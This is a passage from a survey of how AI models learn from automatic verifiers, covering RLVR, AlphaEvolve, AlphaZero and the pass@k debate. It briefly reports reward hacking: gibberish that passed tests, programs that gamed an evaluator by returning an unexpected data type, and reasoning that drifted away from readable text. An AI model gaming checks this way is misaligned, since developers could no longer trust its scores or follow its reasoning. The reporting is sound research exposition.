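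Developers have trained several other models, including Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1, on the results of running code, according to *SWE-RM* (2025). *What Broke & Why* (2026), however, describes a failed attempt to train an agent on about 280 SWE-bench problems. The agent had to issue a long series of commands before it received a single pass-or-fail reward.

Meta's team took several steps to help Code World Model learn from tasks like these:

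- For problems that the model never solved, they initially put the hidden tests in the prompt. This raised the pass rate from zero to about 30%, and they removed the tests later in training. STaR's hints served a similar purpose.
- A failed fix received a reward of 0 if it was similar enough to the human fix, and −1 otherwise.
- They collected the best successful attempts after reinforcement learning, retrained an earlier version of the model on them, and repeated the process. Over successive rounds, the retrained model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30% to 37% and then 43%.

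The similarity reward gives the model something to learn from when every attempt fails, but it comes from human text, not from running the code. The tests did not check how the model reached a fix, so some attempts containing gibberish passed. Training reinforced the gibberish until the team began to filter it out.

### Program search with an automatic evaluator

Some tasks have a natural score, such as how fast a program runs, which says more about a candidate than a pass or a fail. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that uses scores of this kind to search for better programs. The user supplies a starting program, which can be very simple, and an evaluation function that runs any program and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

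1. Choose some earlier programs from a database, along with their scores.
2. Put them in a prompt and have Gemini propose changes to one of them.
3. Run the changed program and score it.
4. Add the program and its score to the database.

The verdicts determine which programs appear in later prompts, but they don't change Gemini's weights, so the model is no better at the next problem after the search ends.

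The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which needs 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The usual method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it at two levels handles 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method was the first improvement in 56 years among methods of this type, which also work recursively on larger matrices. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each proposed method to whole or half numbers so that the method would be exact rather than approximate.

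Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centers, which gained 0.7% in capacity, according to Buntz (2025) in *Why Google DeepMind’s AlphaEvolve incremental math and server wins could signal future R&D payoffs*.

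For many of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searched for the answer instead of evolving the answer directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that calls to a language model take a lot of compute, but a search program that the model writes can then run on a large scale with little compute. The evaluator has to be robust, though. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) mentions programs that got a high score by returning an unexpected type of data.

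A similar evaluator can also be used to update the model's weights. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which they used to train OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on one problem at a time. Each run had 50 training steps of 512 attempts, 25,600 in total, and cost about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one record-breaking attempt. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt in proportion to e^(βR), where R is its score and β controls how strongly training favors the best attempts. If two attempts score 1.0 and 1.1 and β is 20, the better one gets e², or about 7.4, times as much weight. Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust β automatically, because a high β makes early training unstable and a low β gives later improvements too little extra weight to learn from.

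| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| GPU program, running time on an A100 chip | 4,531 μs | none listed | 2,198 μs |
| GPU program, running time on an H100 chip | 1,371 μs | none listed | 1,161 μs |
| AtCoder programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
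| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | none listed | 0.71 |

The minimum overlap problem is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no single difference between the groups occurs too often. Any valid construction proves an upper bound, and the evaluator only has to calculate that bound.

These results don't settle whether updating the weights works better than search alone. The earlier systems used different models, and the comparison with an open-source version of AlphaEvolve isn't quite fair. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that that version's prompts grew so long that many answers ran out of space. An intermediate option is to keep the weights fixed and let the system revise a memory of what it has learned. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) applies this approach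 to some of the same problems.

### AlphaZero and the rules of a game

All these systems start from a language model trained on a lot of human code. A game can provide enough feedback to train a system from scratch. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained AlphaZero without any human games.

AlphaZero's neural network started with random parameters. It takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v. Before each move, a search similar to AlphaProof's runs 800 simulations. The search produces a new set of move probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's own. AlphaZero then picks a move using π and continues playing against itself until the game ends. The rules give the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and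 −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves. The (z − v)² term makes the prediction match the result, the sum moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. The verdicts therefore update the weights, although AlphaZero also searches when it plays.

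The chess version trained for nine hours on 44 million games generated on 5,000 of Google's AI chips. It overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, after four hours. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. During training, it rediscovered the 12 most common human openings.

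AlphaZero could start from random play because even a badly played game has a result, whereas a random string of characters almost never passes a test suite. Self-play also kept the results informative, because the opponent improved at the same rate. With three possible results, the result of a game carries at most log2(3), or about 1.6 bits, so the results of 44 million games carry less than 9 megabytes. AlphaZero also learned from the search probabilities at every position, which come from working out the consequences of the rules.

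People still supplied the rules, a way to represent the board and moves, the typical number of legal moves, and a limit on the length of a game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so each game needed its own training run.

### When a simulator differs from reality

AlphaZero trained in a program that implemented the rules of chess exactly, so its environment matched the real game. Most simulators only approximate the system they represent, and a model trained in one may learn to rely on its errors.

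Code World Model can simulate Python, and the real interpreter can check the simulation. Meta's team gave the model functions with specific inputs and had it predict each run line by line. On CruxEval, a public benchmark, the model predicted 96.9% of the states (the values of all the variables at a given point) exactly, but it got the final output right for only 88.0% of the functions. On functions held back from the team's own dataset, the figures were 96.4% and 94.4%.

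A small error rate per step can add up over a long run. If a simulator had a 3% chance of error at each step, independently of the others, a 10-step run would have no errors 74% of the time, and a 100-step run only 5% of the time. On CruxEval, Code World Model gave the wrong output for about one function in eight. If a developer used it as the verifier, training could reward programs that work only in the simulation.

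This example involves a learned simulator of a programming language, so its error rates don't apply to simulators of robots or chemical reactions. The gap was also unusually easy to measure because the real code is easy to run. Developers have the most reason to use a simulator when real tests are slow or expensive, but then they have few real results to check it against.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) shows how the cost of training models pushes developers towards simulation. It describes a model that proposes ways to improve other language models. Testing each proposal would require training a model, so another language model predicts the improvement from records of real past experiments. Most of the rewards used to update the proposing model's weights are these predictions rather than measured improvements.

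### Laboratory results

*Scientific feedback reveals productive regimes beyond training conventions* (2025) used measured results to train a small neural network that is not a language model. The network selects three ingredients for a Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which joins carbon to nitrogen, to reach a requested yield (the amount of product as a percentage of the theoretical maximum). The reward is the negative of the difference between the requested and measured yields, so a measured yield of 65% scores −15 if the request was 80%.

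After 2,000 reward evaluations, two different training methods both reduced the average error to about 30 percentage points, which is still large. But the network assigned about 70% of its probability to options that were missing from its earlier training examples. Feedback from measurements had changed the network's weights, moving its choices well away from the data it started with.

Each reward in this study came from a published table of 3,955 measured combinations, and the network could choose only from those. The yields were new to the network, but nobody ran new reactions to obtain them.

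*LabEvolver* (2026) describes a system that collects new measurements. A language-model agent controls a laboratory robot that pours set amounts of liquid, adjusts a solution's acidity, or adjusts its acidity and electrical conductivity together. The agent uses measurements taken during the task to choose its next action. The model's weights don't change, but the system turns the results into reusable guidance for later tasks. The measurements provide facts that nobody had written down, such as the acidity of the solution in a particular beaker, but these are hardly scientific discoveries.

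*OPERA* (2026) is about agents for laboratory optics experiments, but it used simulated data to compare different kinds of feedback.

### Cost and speed

The cost of checking a candidate limits how a developer can use the result. The figures below aren't strictly comparable, because some include the cost of generating the candidate and others cover only the check.

| System | Speed or cost of verdicts | What the verdicts change |
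|---|---|---|
| Code execution in *CWM* | Tens of thousands of code snippets per second | Weights |
| Test suites in Chen and colleagues | One verdict after up to 200 turns of work by the agent | Weights |
| AlphaZero, chess | About 1,400 games per second on 5,000 chips | Weights |
| AlphaEvolve | From seconds to about 100 hours of computing per program | Later prompts |
| TTT-Discover | About 2 cents per attempt, including generation | Weights |
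| Reaction yields | Immediate lookup, but only 3,955 results | Weights |
| LabEvolver | One physical operation at a time | Stored guidance |

Meta's code service can return more results in one second than the reaction table contains. At 10,000 checks per second, it could check 5.3 million programs, the number of attempts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, in about nine minutes. A laboratory running 1,000 reactions a day (a hypothetical figure) would need more than 14 years to run that many.

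A measurement can carry more information than a pass or a fail. A yield recorded to the nearest percentage point has 101 possible values, so it could carry up to 6.7 bits, though some of that would be noise. The extra information doesn't come close to making up for measurements being many thousands of times slower. This slowness probably explains why the reaction study used such a small network and why it makes sense for laboratory agents to keep their weights fixed.

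A better generator also makes slow evaluations more practical because it needs fewer of them. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of samples from smaller language models, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so it can spend longer evaluating each one. However, they exclude tasks that require people to carry out experiments.

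### Which verdicts are measurements

Yang and colleagues classify as environment-grounded rewards execution results, formal acceptance, game outcomes and observable changes in the environment. This grouping makes sense if the concern is whether a person has to judge each attempt. But it mixes computed consequences with measurements, and that difference matters when asking what a model can learn beyond human text.

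Test results, chess results, simulator outputs and the mathematical bounds that AlphaEvolve found are computed consequences, even when nobody knew them before, as with the 48-multiplication method. Sensor readings, new yield figures and running times on real chips are physical measurements. Meta's programming-contest tasks used both, because a program had to give the right outputs within a time limit.

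Most of the systems that learned from very large numbers of verdicts therefore learned from computed results. The reaction network trained on old physical measurements, while LabEvolver made new measurements but did not train on them. TTT-Discover updated a large language model's weights using new measurements, but these only recorded how fast programs ran on particular chips.

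## The starting model: what it inherits from human text

A verifier can only check the answers a generator produces, whether it checks them by computation or by measurement. The first answers come from a model trained on human text, so that text affects which answers the training loop can find. Researchers agree on this but disagree about whether training against a verifier gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

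### The sampling budget

If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Pass rate of one sample | 8 samples | 256 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 23% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.03% | 1.0% |

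If a problem's pass rate is one in a million, 10,000 samples have only about a 1% chance of including a success, and an even chance takes about 693,000 samples. RLVR usually draws far fewer per problem. A run that samples eight answers to a problem on each of 20 passes through the data draws 160 in all. If the problem's pass rate is 1 in 1,000 and stays the same throughout the run, those 160 samples have a 15% chance of including a success.

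A language model gives every token some positive probability, but a correct answer can still be too rare to sample, which leaves no correct samples for a filter to keep. This is why STaR failed with GPT-2, and why AlphaProof needed human code, mathematics and proofs before it could learn from Lean.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

Reinforcement learning has produced new strategies in games, and many researchers expected the same from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after RLVR training. The mathematics tests used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination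 (AIME). The study also tested two programming models and one that answers questions about images.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and math questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher than the trained version's when both had 128 attempts per question. The programming and image results followed the same pattern.

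In one of their own runs, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and held back 821 others for testing:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
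| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled accuracy on the held-out problems, with almost no drop in pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

The trained models solved almost no problems that their starting models had not solved. A Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 programming problems, another starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, only one of which was new.

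Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning in RLVR-trained models was already present in their base models. For comparison, they tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k, so pass@k can detect new abilities that a model acquires from a teacher.

However, some of the paper's results don't fit its claim that base models always score higher at large k. One of the six reinforcement learning algorithms it compares, Reinforce++, scored 0.5 or 0.6 points above the base model at pass@256 on all three sets of problems. Those gains are too small to show that reinforcement learning expanded the model's abilities.

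### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

With enough attempts, a model can also get a right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model solved 25 GSM8K problems in less than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. On the hardest AIME problems, they found sound reasoning for five of the six that the base model solved and four of the six that the trained model solved.

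This kind of checking is difficult, and one of their published examples contains mistakes. The problem gives the number of a town's 900 residents who own each of four things, and the numbers who own exactly two and exactly three. The task is to find how many own all four. The base model correctly answers 73, and Yue and colleagues present its solution as an example of correct reasoning. But the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other.

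In June 2025, Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning (the "chain of thought") are correct. On this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by RLVR, scored higher than the original at every k up to 1,024. In their own training run, the improvement began early and carried over to new questions.

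This is good evidence that RLVR improves reasoning, but it depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter language model whose reliability was confirmed by manual checks. A judge that rejects sound but untidy reasoning would underrate the base model, which has not been trained to lay out its work.

Lucky guesses also can't explain the programming results, because a guess almost never passes a full set of tests. But the evidence on programming is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite another group's trained model that kept its lead over the base model on a recent programming benchmark, even with many attempts.

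### Longer training and overtraining

The training runs may have been too short or too narrow. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's group found new reasoning patterns after RLVR but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Liu's group suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and ended before the model had explored enough. Longer training alone is not enough, since pass@256 kept falling in Yue and colleagues' longest run.

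Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the fall. If a problem's pass rate is 1 in 8, its pass@256 is within about 10^−15 of 1. Further training on such a problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model's probability on fewer solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

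A fall in the total number of problems solved can hide gains on individual problems. Of 976 held-out problems, the base model failed all 256 attempts on 265, and the final model solved 38 of those. But the final model failed on 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

Some of these changes are noise. Of the 38 gains, 21 rest on a single correct answer, which would be equally likely to fall in either set of 256 attempts if the problem's pass rate had not changed. Only three gains rest on five or more correct answers. With an unchanged pass rate, the chance that five successes would all fall in the later set is about 3%, so with this many problems, some of those three could also be luck. The losses are better supported, because the base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times.

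Yuan and colleagues found stronger evidence when they updated the model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO gets no training signal from eight failed answers, but their method gives each one a reward of −1. Training then makes those wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for answers the model hasn't sampled. A less extreme version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. It changed pass@256 by 0.4 points or less on the other three benchmarks.

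### Where the losses fall

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, July 2026) looks more closely at which problems a model loses the ability to solve. Zhou sorted 3,000 problems by the base model's pass rate and trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times. The losses were concentrated on problems that the base model solved between about 0.2% and 10% of the time, where pass@256 fell by an average of 39 points. Problems that were practically out of the base model's reach remained so after training.

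Zhou's explanation is that the rare correct answers seldom appear in time for training to reinforce them. If the pass rate is 1%, a group of eight samples has a 92% chance of containing no correct answer. The problem then produces no useful reward, while updates on other problems keep changing the same parameters and can make the correct answer even rarer before it is reinforced.

As a test, Zhou sampled the base model eight times on each problem. If no sample was correct, training kept the model close to its original behavior on that problem instead of applying the GRPO update. On Omni-MATH, pass@1 was 29.0%, compared with 25.1% for ordinary GRPO, and pass@256 was 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. The number of lost problems in the vulnerable range fell from an average of 654 to 91. These counts are hard to reconcile with another of Zhou's tables, which lists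 only about 201 losses across all problems under GRPO, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

When a problem has no success in eight attempts, Zhou recommends protecting it from the reward update, while Yuan and colleagues recommend concentrating training on it. These treatments are nearly opposite, but both improved pass@256, so it is hard to say exactly what causes the losses. Both also weaken or remove some of the updates that ordinary RLVR would make, which suggests that it does avoidable damage in this respect.

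### Adding a few worked solutions

A developer can also show the model how to solve problems just beyond its current ability. Cai, Fang and colleagues do this in three rounds in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). In each round, they sample the model 256 times on every training problem and choose 20 that it solves rarely or not at all. They train it on a teacher's written solutions to those 20 problems, then run GRPO on a range of problems suited to its level at that point.

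Across five models and three math benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models had failed 538 problems in total, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that their base models had solved, which left 350 unsolved.

This shows that a very small amount of outside help can have a large effect, but not that verdicts alone would have been enough. The base scores also look too low. Cai and colleagues report 17.7% at pass@1 on the MATH500 benchmark for Qwen2.5-7B, while Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% for the same model. Cai and colleagues also report 0% at pass@1 on the 2024 AIME for another starting model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues considered strong enough to judge other models' reasoning. Some of the improvement may come from learning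 to finish an answer in the expected format. Yuan and colleagues found a similar effect: scores rose, especially for the base model, when they accepted a correct answer in any box instead of only in the expected place.

Rewriting a hard problem can help a model learn without a teacher's worked solution. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes taking problems that a model had failed in all eight attempts, hiding a number in the question, and supplying the original answer. The model had to work backwards to find the hidden number. Training on these versions instead of the originals raised accuracy on Minerva from 15.8% to 26.5%. The method still needs the correct answer to the original problem.

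### Changes inside the model

If RLVR only changes how often a model uses its existing abilities, the model's internal processing might stay much the same. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, at 13 points during its training. They inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a faulty example above a sound one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

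For one kind of error, the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 points, with no clear trend, and the scores for two other kinds were similarly flat. The same method easily distinguished early from late versions of the model at the final answer, with a score of 0.93, but could barely do so during the reasoning. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

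That supports sharpening, but only for one small model and school-level arithmetic. They first examined the model after 200 steps of RLVR, so they could have missed an earlier change. The model also improved only slightly, from 58.0% to 61.3% at pass@1. Its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, unlike in Yue and colleagues' experiments, but that is a gain of only about three problems out of 128.

The sample-difficulty paper, from May 2026, reports internal changes that look more like something new. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that became more strongly associated with reasoning words when they trained on one level of difficulty but not on the others. They found 5 such features for easy problems, 4 for medium and 35 for hard.

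These features emerged in the sense that their scores rose during training, but the experiment doesn't show that they were absent from the base model. They also didn't reliably improve reasoning, since training on hard problems gave the worst results of the three difficulty levels. Some of the patterns strengthened by training were superficial, such as the letters that label points in geometry. So this finding doesn't contradict Bangera and Gupta's, which covers a different model and a much narrower question. Neither finding shows whether RLVR creates a new ability to solve problems.

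### What pass@k can and cannot show

A model may be able to solve a problem even if it has failed it 256 times. If the true pass rate is 1 in 1,000, the model fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time. A later success could mean that training raised the pass rate to, say, 1 in 100, rather than that the model learned something entirely new. Pass@k can also overstate ability, because it counts lucky answers as successes unless the reasoning is checked.

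The measured limit depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Yue and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and Zhou all used a temperature of 0.6, which makes unlikely tokens even rarer, and excluded the least likely tokens at each step. Some answers to which the model gives some probability can therefore never appear.

Pass@k does show what a developer can expect from a given number of samples, which is often more useful to know for the training loop. In the earlier example with two inequalities, training on the easier one raised the pass rate on the harder one from 1 in 8,000 to 2.7%. With 256 samples, the chance of proving the harder one at least once rises from about 3% to 99.9%. This can accurately be called sharpening, because the model already used the individual step 5% of the time, or expansion, because the model now solves more problems. Part of the dispute is about which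 description to use.

Despite the contrast between their papers' titles, both sides find that ordinary RLVR mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, and that long training can make it lose some rare solutions. Neither claims that a model can learn from successes it never has. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment, while their critics mostly propose changes to the standard recipe. They still disagree about how much new ability a better recipe can produce without a teacher.

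Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and none used a model with more than 32 billion. AI systems have since solved problems that no person had solved, but that doesn't settle the dispute, which depends on how often the same model would have found those solutions before it was trained against a verifier.

### Loss of variety in provers

Lean rules out lucky guesses, so it shows more clearly what happens to the variety of a model's proofs. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026) tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, an open prover trained by reinforcement learning, on the 244 miniF2F test problems. The prover solved 38 problems with 16 attempts per problem and 42 with 32 attempts, and it still solved 42 with 64.

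Burton then began most attempts with a common Lean tactic, such as one that simplifies the goal, and had the prover continue from there. It now solved 55 problems with 16 attempts and 60 with 64. Rewording the instructions left the score at 38, and adding irrelevant comments lowered it to 25, so varying the prompt was not enough by itself. Most of the gains came on problems that other provers solved routinely. The prover could evidently finish these proofs but seldom started them the right way.

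The loss of variety may be smaller under better conditions. In the comparison with Goedel-Prover, this prover solved 50.0% of the problems with 32 attempts, whereas Burton measured 17.2%. Burton allowed only 1,024 tokens per attempt, which may have cut off some proofs.

The base version of the prover proved nothing, with or without the suggested tactics, and more than half of its outputs contained the "sorry" placeholder. Burton concludes that reinforcement learning created both the ability to prove theorems and the loss of variety. Creating that ability would be a striking case of expansion, but DeepSeek had also trained the model on existing proofs between the base version and the final one. Burton didn't test that intermediate version, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of either effect came from reinforcement learning.

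Sampling more randomly is only a partial remedy. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of their trained models until the outputs were as varied, token by token, as the base model's. This helped slightly at large k, but the base model still did better. A higher temperature can vary the wording of a solution without restoring an approach that training has made very unlikely.

### How far the reasoning text drifts

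A reward for correct answers doesn't require readable reasoning, so the text could drift away from human language as training goes on. Yue and colleagues measured how surprising a trained model's text is to its base model, using perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)))

Here x is the problem, y_t is the token at position t, T is the length of the response, and P is the base model's probability. A perplexity of 2 means the base model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

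Under the base model, the trained model's responses had perplexities similar to the lowest among the base model's own responses, so they were about as predictable as its most typical text. This suggests very little drift, but the test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can hide large changes at a few positions. Bangera and Gupta cite an analysis by Meng and colleagues, which found that RLVR hardly changes the token probabilities at most positions but changes them a lot at a few.

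Other training runs produced clearer signs of drift. According to Wen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. Code World Model produced gibberish until Meta's team filtered it out. In the sample-difficulty paper, a model trained repeatedly on one hard geometry problem earned the reward by writing only the answer, with no reasoning. The paper also reports that KL divergence from the original model, a direct measure of drift, grew much more in training on a single hard problem than on an easy or medium one.

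A penalty for moving away from the original model can limit drift, but developers often leave it out. Yuan and colleagues set it to zero, and Yue and colleagues left it out of most of their own training runs. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell considerably. These results don't show how far the text would drift in a much longer run, where a model has more time to develop shortcuts that people can't follow.

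### Whether human text is necessary or only saves search

In principle, random typing would eventually produce any program or proof. A short Python function that sorts a list takes about ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 5.8 × 10^51 sequences of that length. If only one of them worked, finding it could take more than 10^32 years at a trillion checks per second.

The starting model in the sorting example wrote a working program three times in eight. Finding one particular sequence among all the possibilities takes about 172 bits of information. At that pass rate, an acceptance supplies only the last 1.4 bits, and pretraining had already supplied the rest. Many different programs sort a list, which reduces the 172-bit total, but only by one bit for each doubling of the number of working programs.

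A learner without human text can do better than random typing by starting with tasks so easy that random attempts sometimes succeed, and building on those. AlphaZero did this in chess, starting from random play, and Minimo, a system that learns to prove theorems, starts from axioms alone. Human text therefore isn't necessary for every kind of learning from a verifier, though Yue and colleagues point out that games have far fewer possible actions than language.

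They also argue that pretraining can hold a model back. Most samples that depart from familiar patterns are nonsense and fail, so training pushes the model back towards what it already knew. A learner without human text might find methods that people never considered, provided it could find any that work. It is unclear how much computing power this would take outside games and small formal systems.

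Some of what a model learns from people can't come from this kind of search. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but a model can't learn from it what an English word means, because that depends on how people use the word. A model trained only on feedback from the proof checker Lean might become excellent at proving theorems and still be unable to read a textbook problem.

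## The problems: who poses them

A training loop also needs problems, and people have written most of those too. A verifier can't replace people here, because it checks whether an answer is right, not whether the question was worth asking. Lean will accept proofs that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3, and so on indefinitely, but a model trained on a million of these would learn hardly more than it did from the first hundred.

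Whether a problem is worth posing depends on the purpose. A problem is useful for training if the model solves it only some of the time and it exercises skills the model will need elsewhere. Mathematicians value a problem when they want to know the answer. A routine exercise can therefore be excellent practice even though nobody cares about the result. The Riemann hypothesis is among the most important open problems in mathematics, but a prover with a pass rate of zero on it could learn nothing from attempting it.

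Human problems also become less useful as training goes on. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) cites an earlier project in which 98.5% of the computing power used to generate proofs produced no successful proof, although the prover had solved only 13.2% of its training statements. It had already solved the easy ones and almost never solved the rest. Dong and Ma also think a model is unlikely to learn college-level techniques from high-school problems alone. AlphaProof got some extra problems by having Gemini write variants of its targets, and other projects have tried using far fewer human problems or none.

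### Theorems from random figures

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system from January 2024, learned olympiad geometry from problems that no person had written. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe how a program made them:

1. Draw a random figure by choosing construction steps at random from a fixed list.
2. Apply rules of geometry and algebra to the figure until nothing new follows.
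3. For each conclusion, trace the proof backwards to find which parts of the figure it needs. Those parts and the conclusion together form a theorem.

Every theorem comes with a proof, because the program reached it by deduction, so no prover has to find one.

The third step also teaches a model to add points to a figure, which is often the hardest part of an olympiad problem because there are infinitely many points to choose from. In one random figure, the program found that line HA is perpendicular to line BC. The proof used two other points, D and E, that aren't needed to draw either line, so the program left them out of the problem and put them in the solution. A model that trains on this example has to learn to add D and E itself.

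Trinh and colleagues generated more than 100 million different theorems from nearly a billion random figures. About 9% of the theorems needed extra points added to the figure. They trained a language model from scratch on these theorems, with no human text. With the model suggesting points and the deduction program working out what followed, the combined system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, none of which was among the 100 million theorems. The best earlier system had solved 10. The deduction program solved 14 by itself and 18 with human-written rules for adding points.

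A later paper, *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), reports that adding points at random, with no trained model, also solves 25 of the 30 problems, and that simple heuristics solve 28. A better deduction program or a longer search may account for part of this, but the results still suggest that deduction rules written by people, plus enough search, could do most of what the trained model did.

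People also chose the construction steps. Taking the centroid of a triangle, for example, is on the list because geometers already found centroids interesting. Trinh and colleagues say steps like this are why some of the random theorems turned out to be well-known results.

The deduction rules limit which problems this method can generate, since a theorem enters the dataset only if the program can prove it. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry's successor solved 42 of 50 olympiad problems. Two of the unsolved problems involve techniques such as inversion, which its deduction program lacked, so generating more random figures wouldn't have helped with them.

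### Learning to pose conjectures

A program can quickly deduce many consequences of a random geometric figure, but a random statement about numbers is usually false or trivial. Outside geometry, researchers have therefore also trained models, called conjecturers, to pose the problems.

Minimo, which Poesia and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts with a randomly initialized language model and the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. Even before training, the model writes only well-formed conjectures, because the system blocks any symbol that would break the syntax. The same model guides the search for a proof, and training favors conjectures that are hard but provable. A failed search may still have proved other statements, and Minimo trains on those as if they had been the goals.

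Minimo comes the closest of these systems to doing without problems written by people, since people supply only the axioms, the formal language and the training method. But Dong and Ma point out that it works in a simplified setting with a finite set of possible proof steps, and that it ran for only five rounds.

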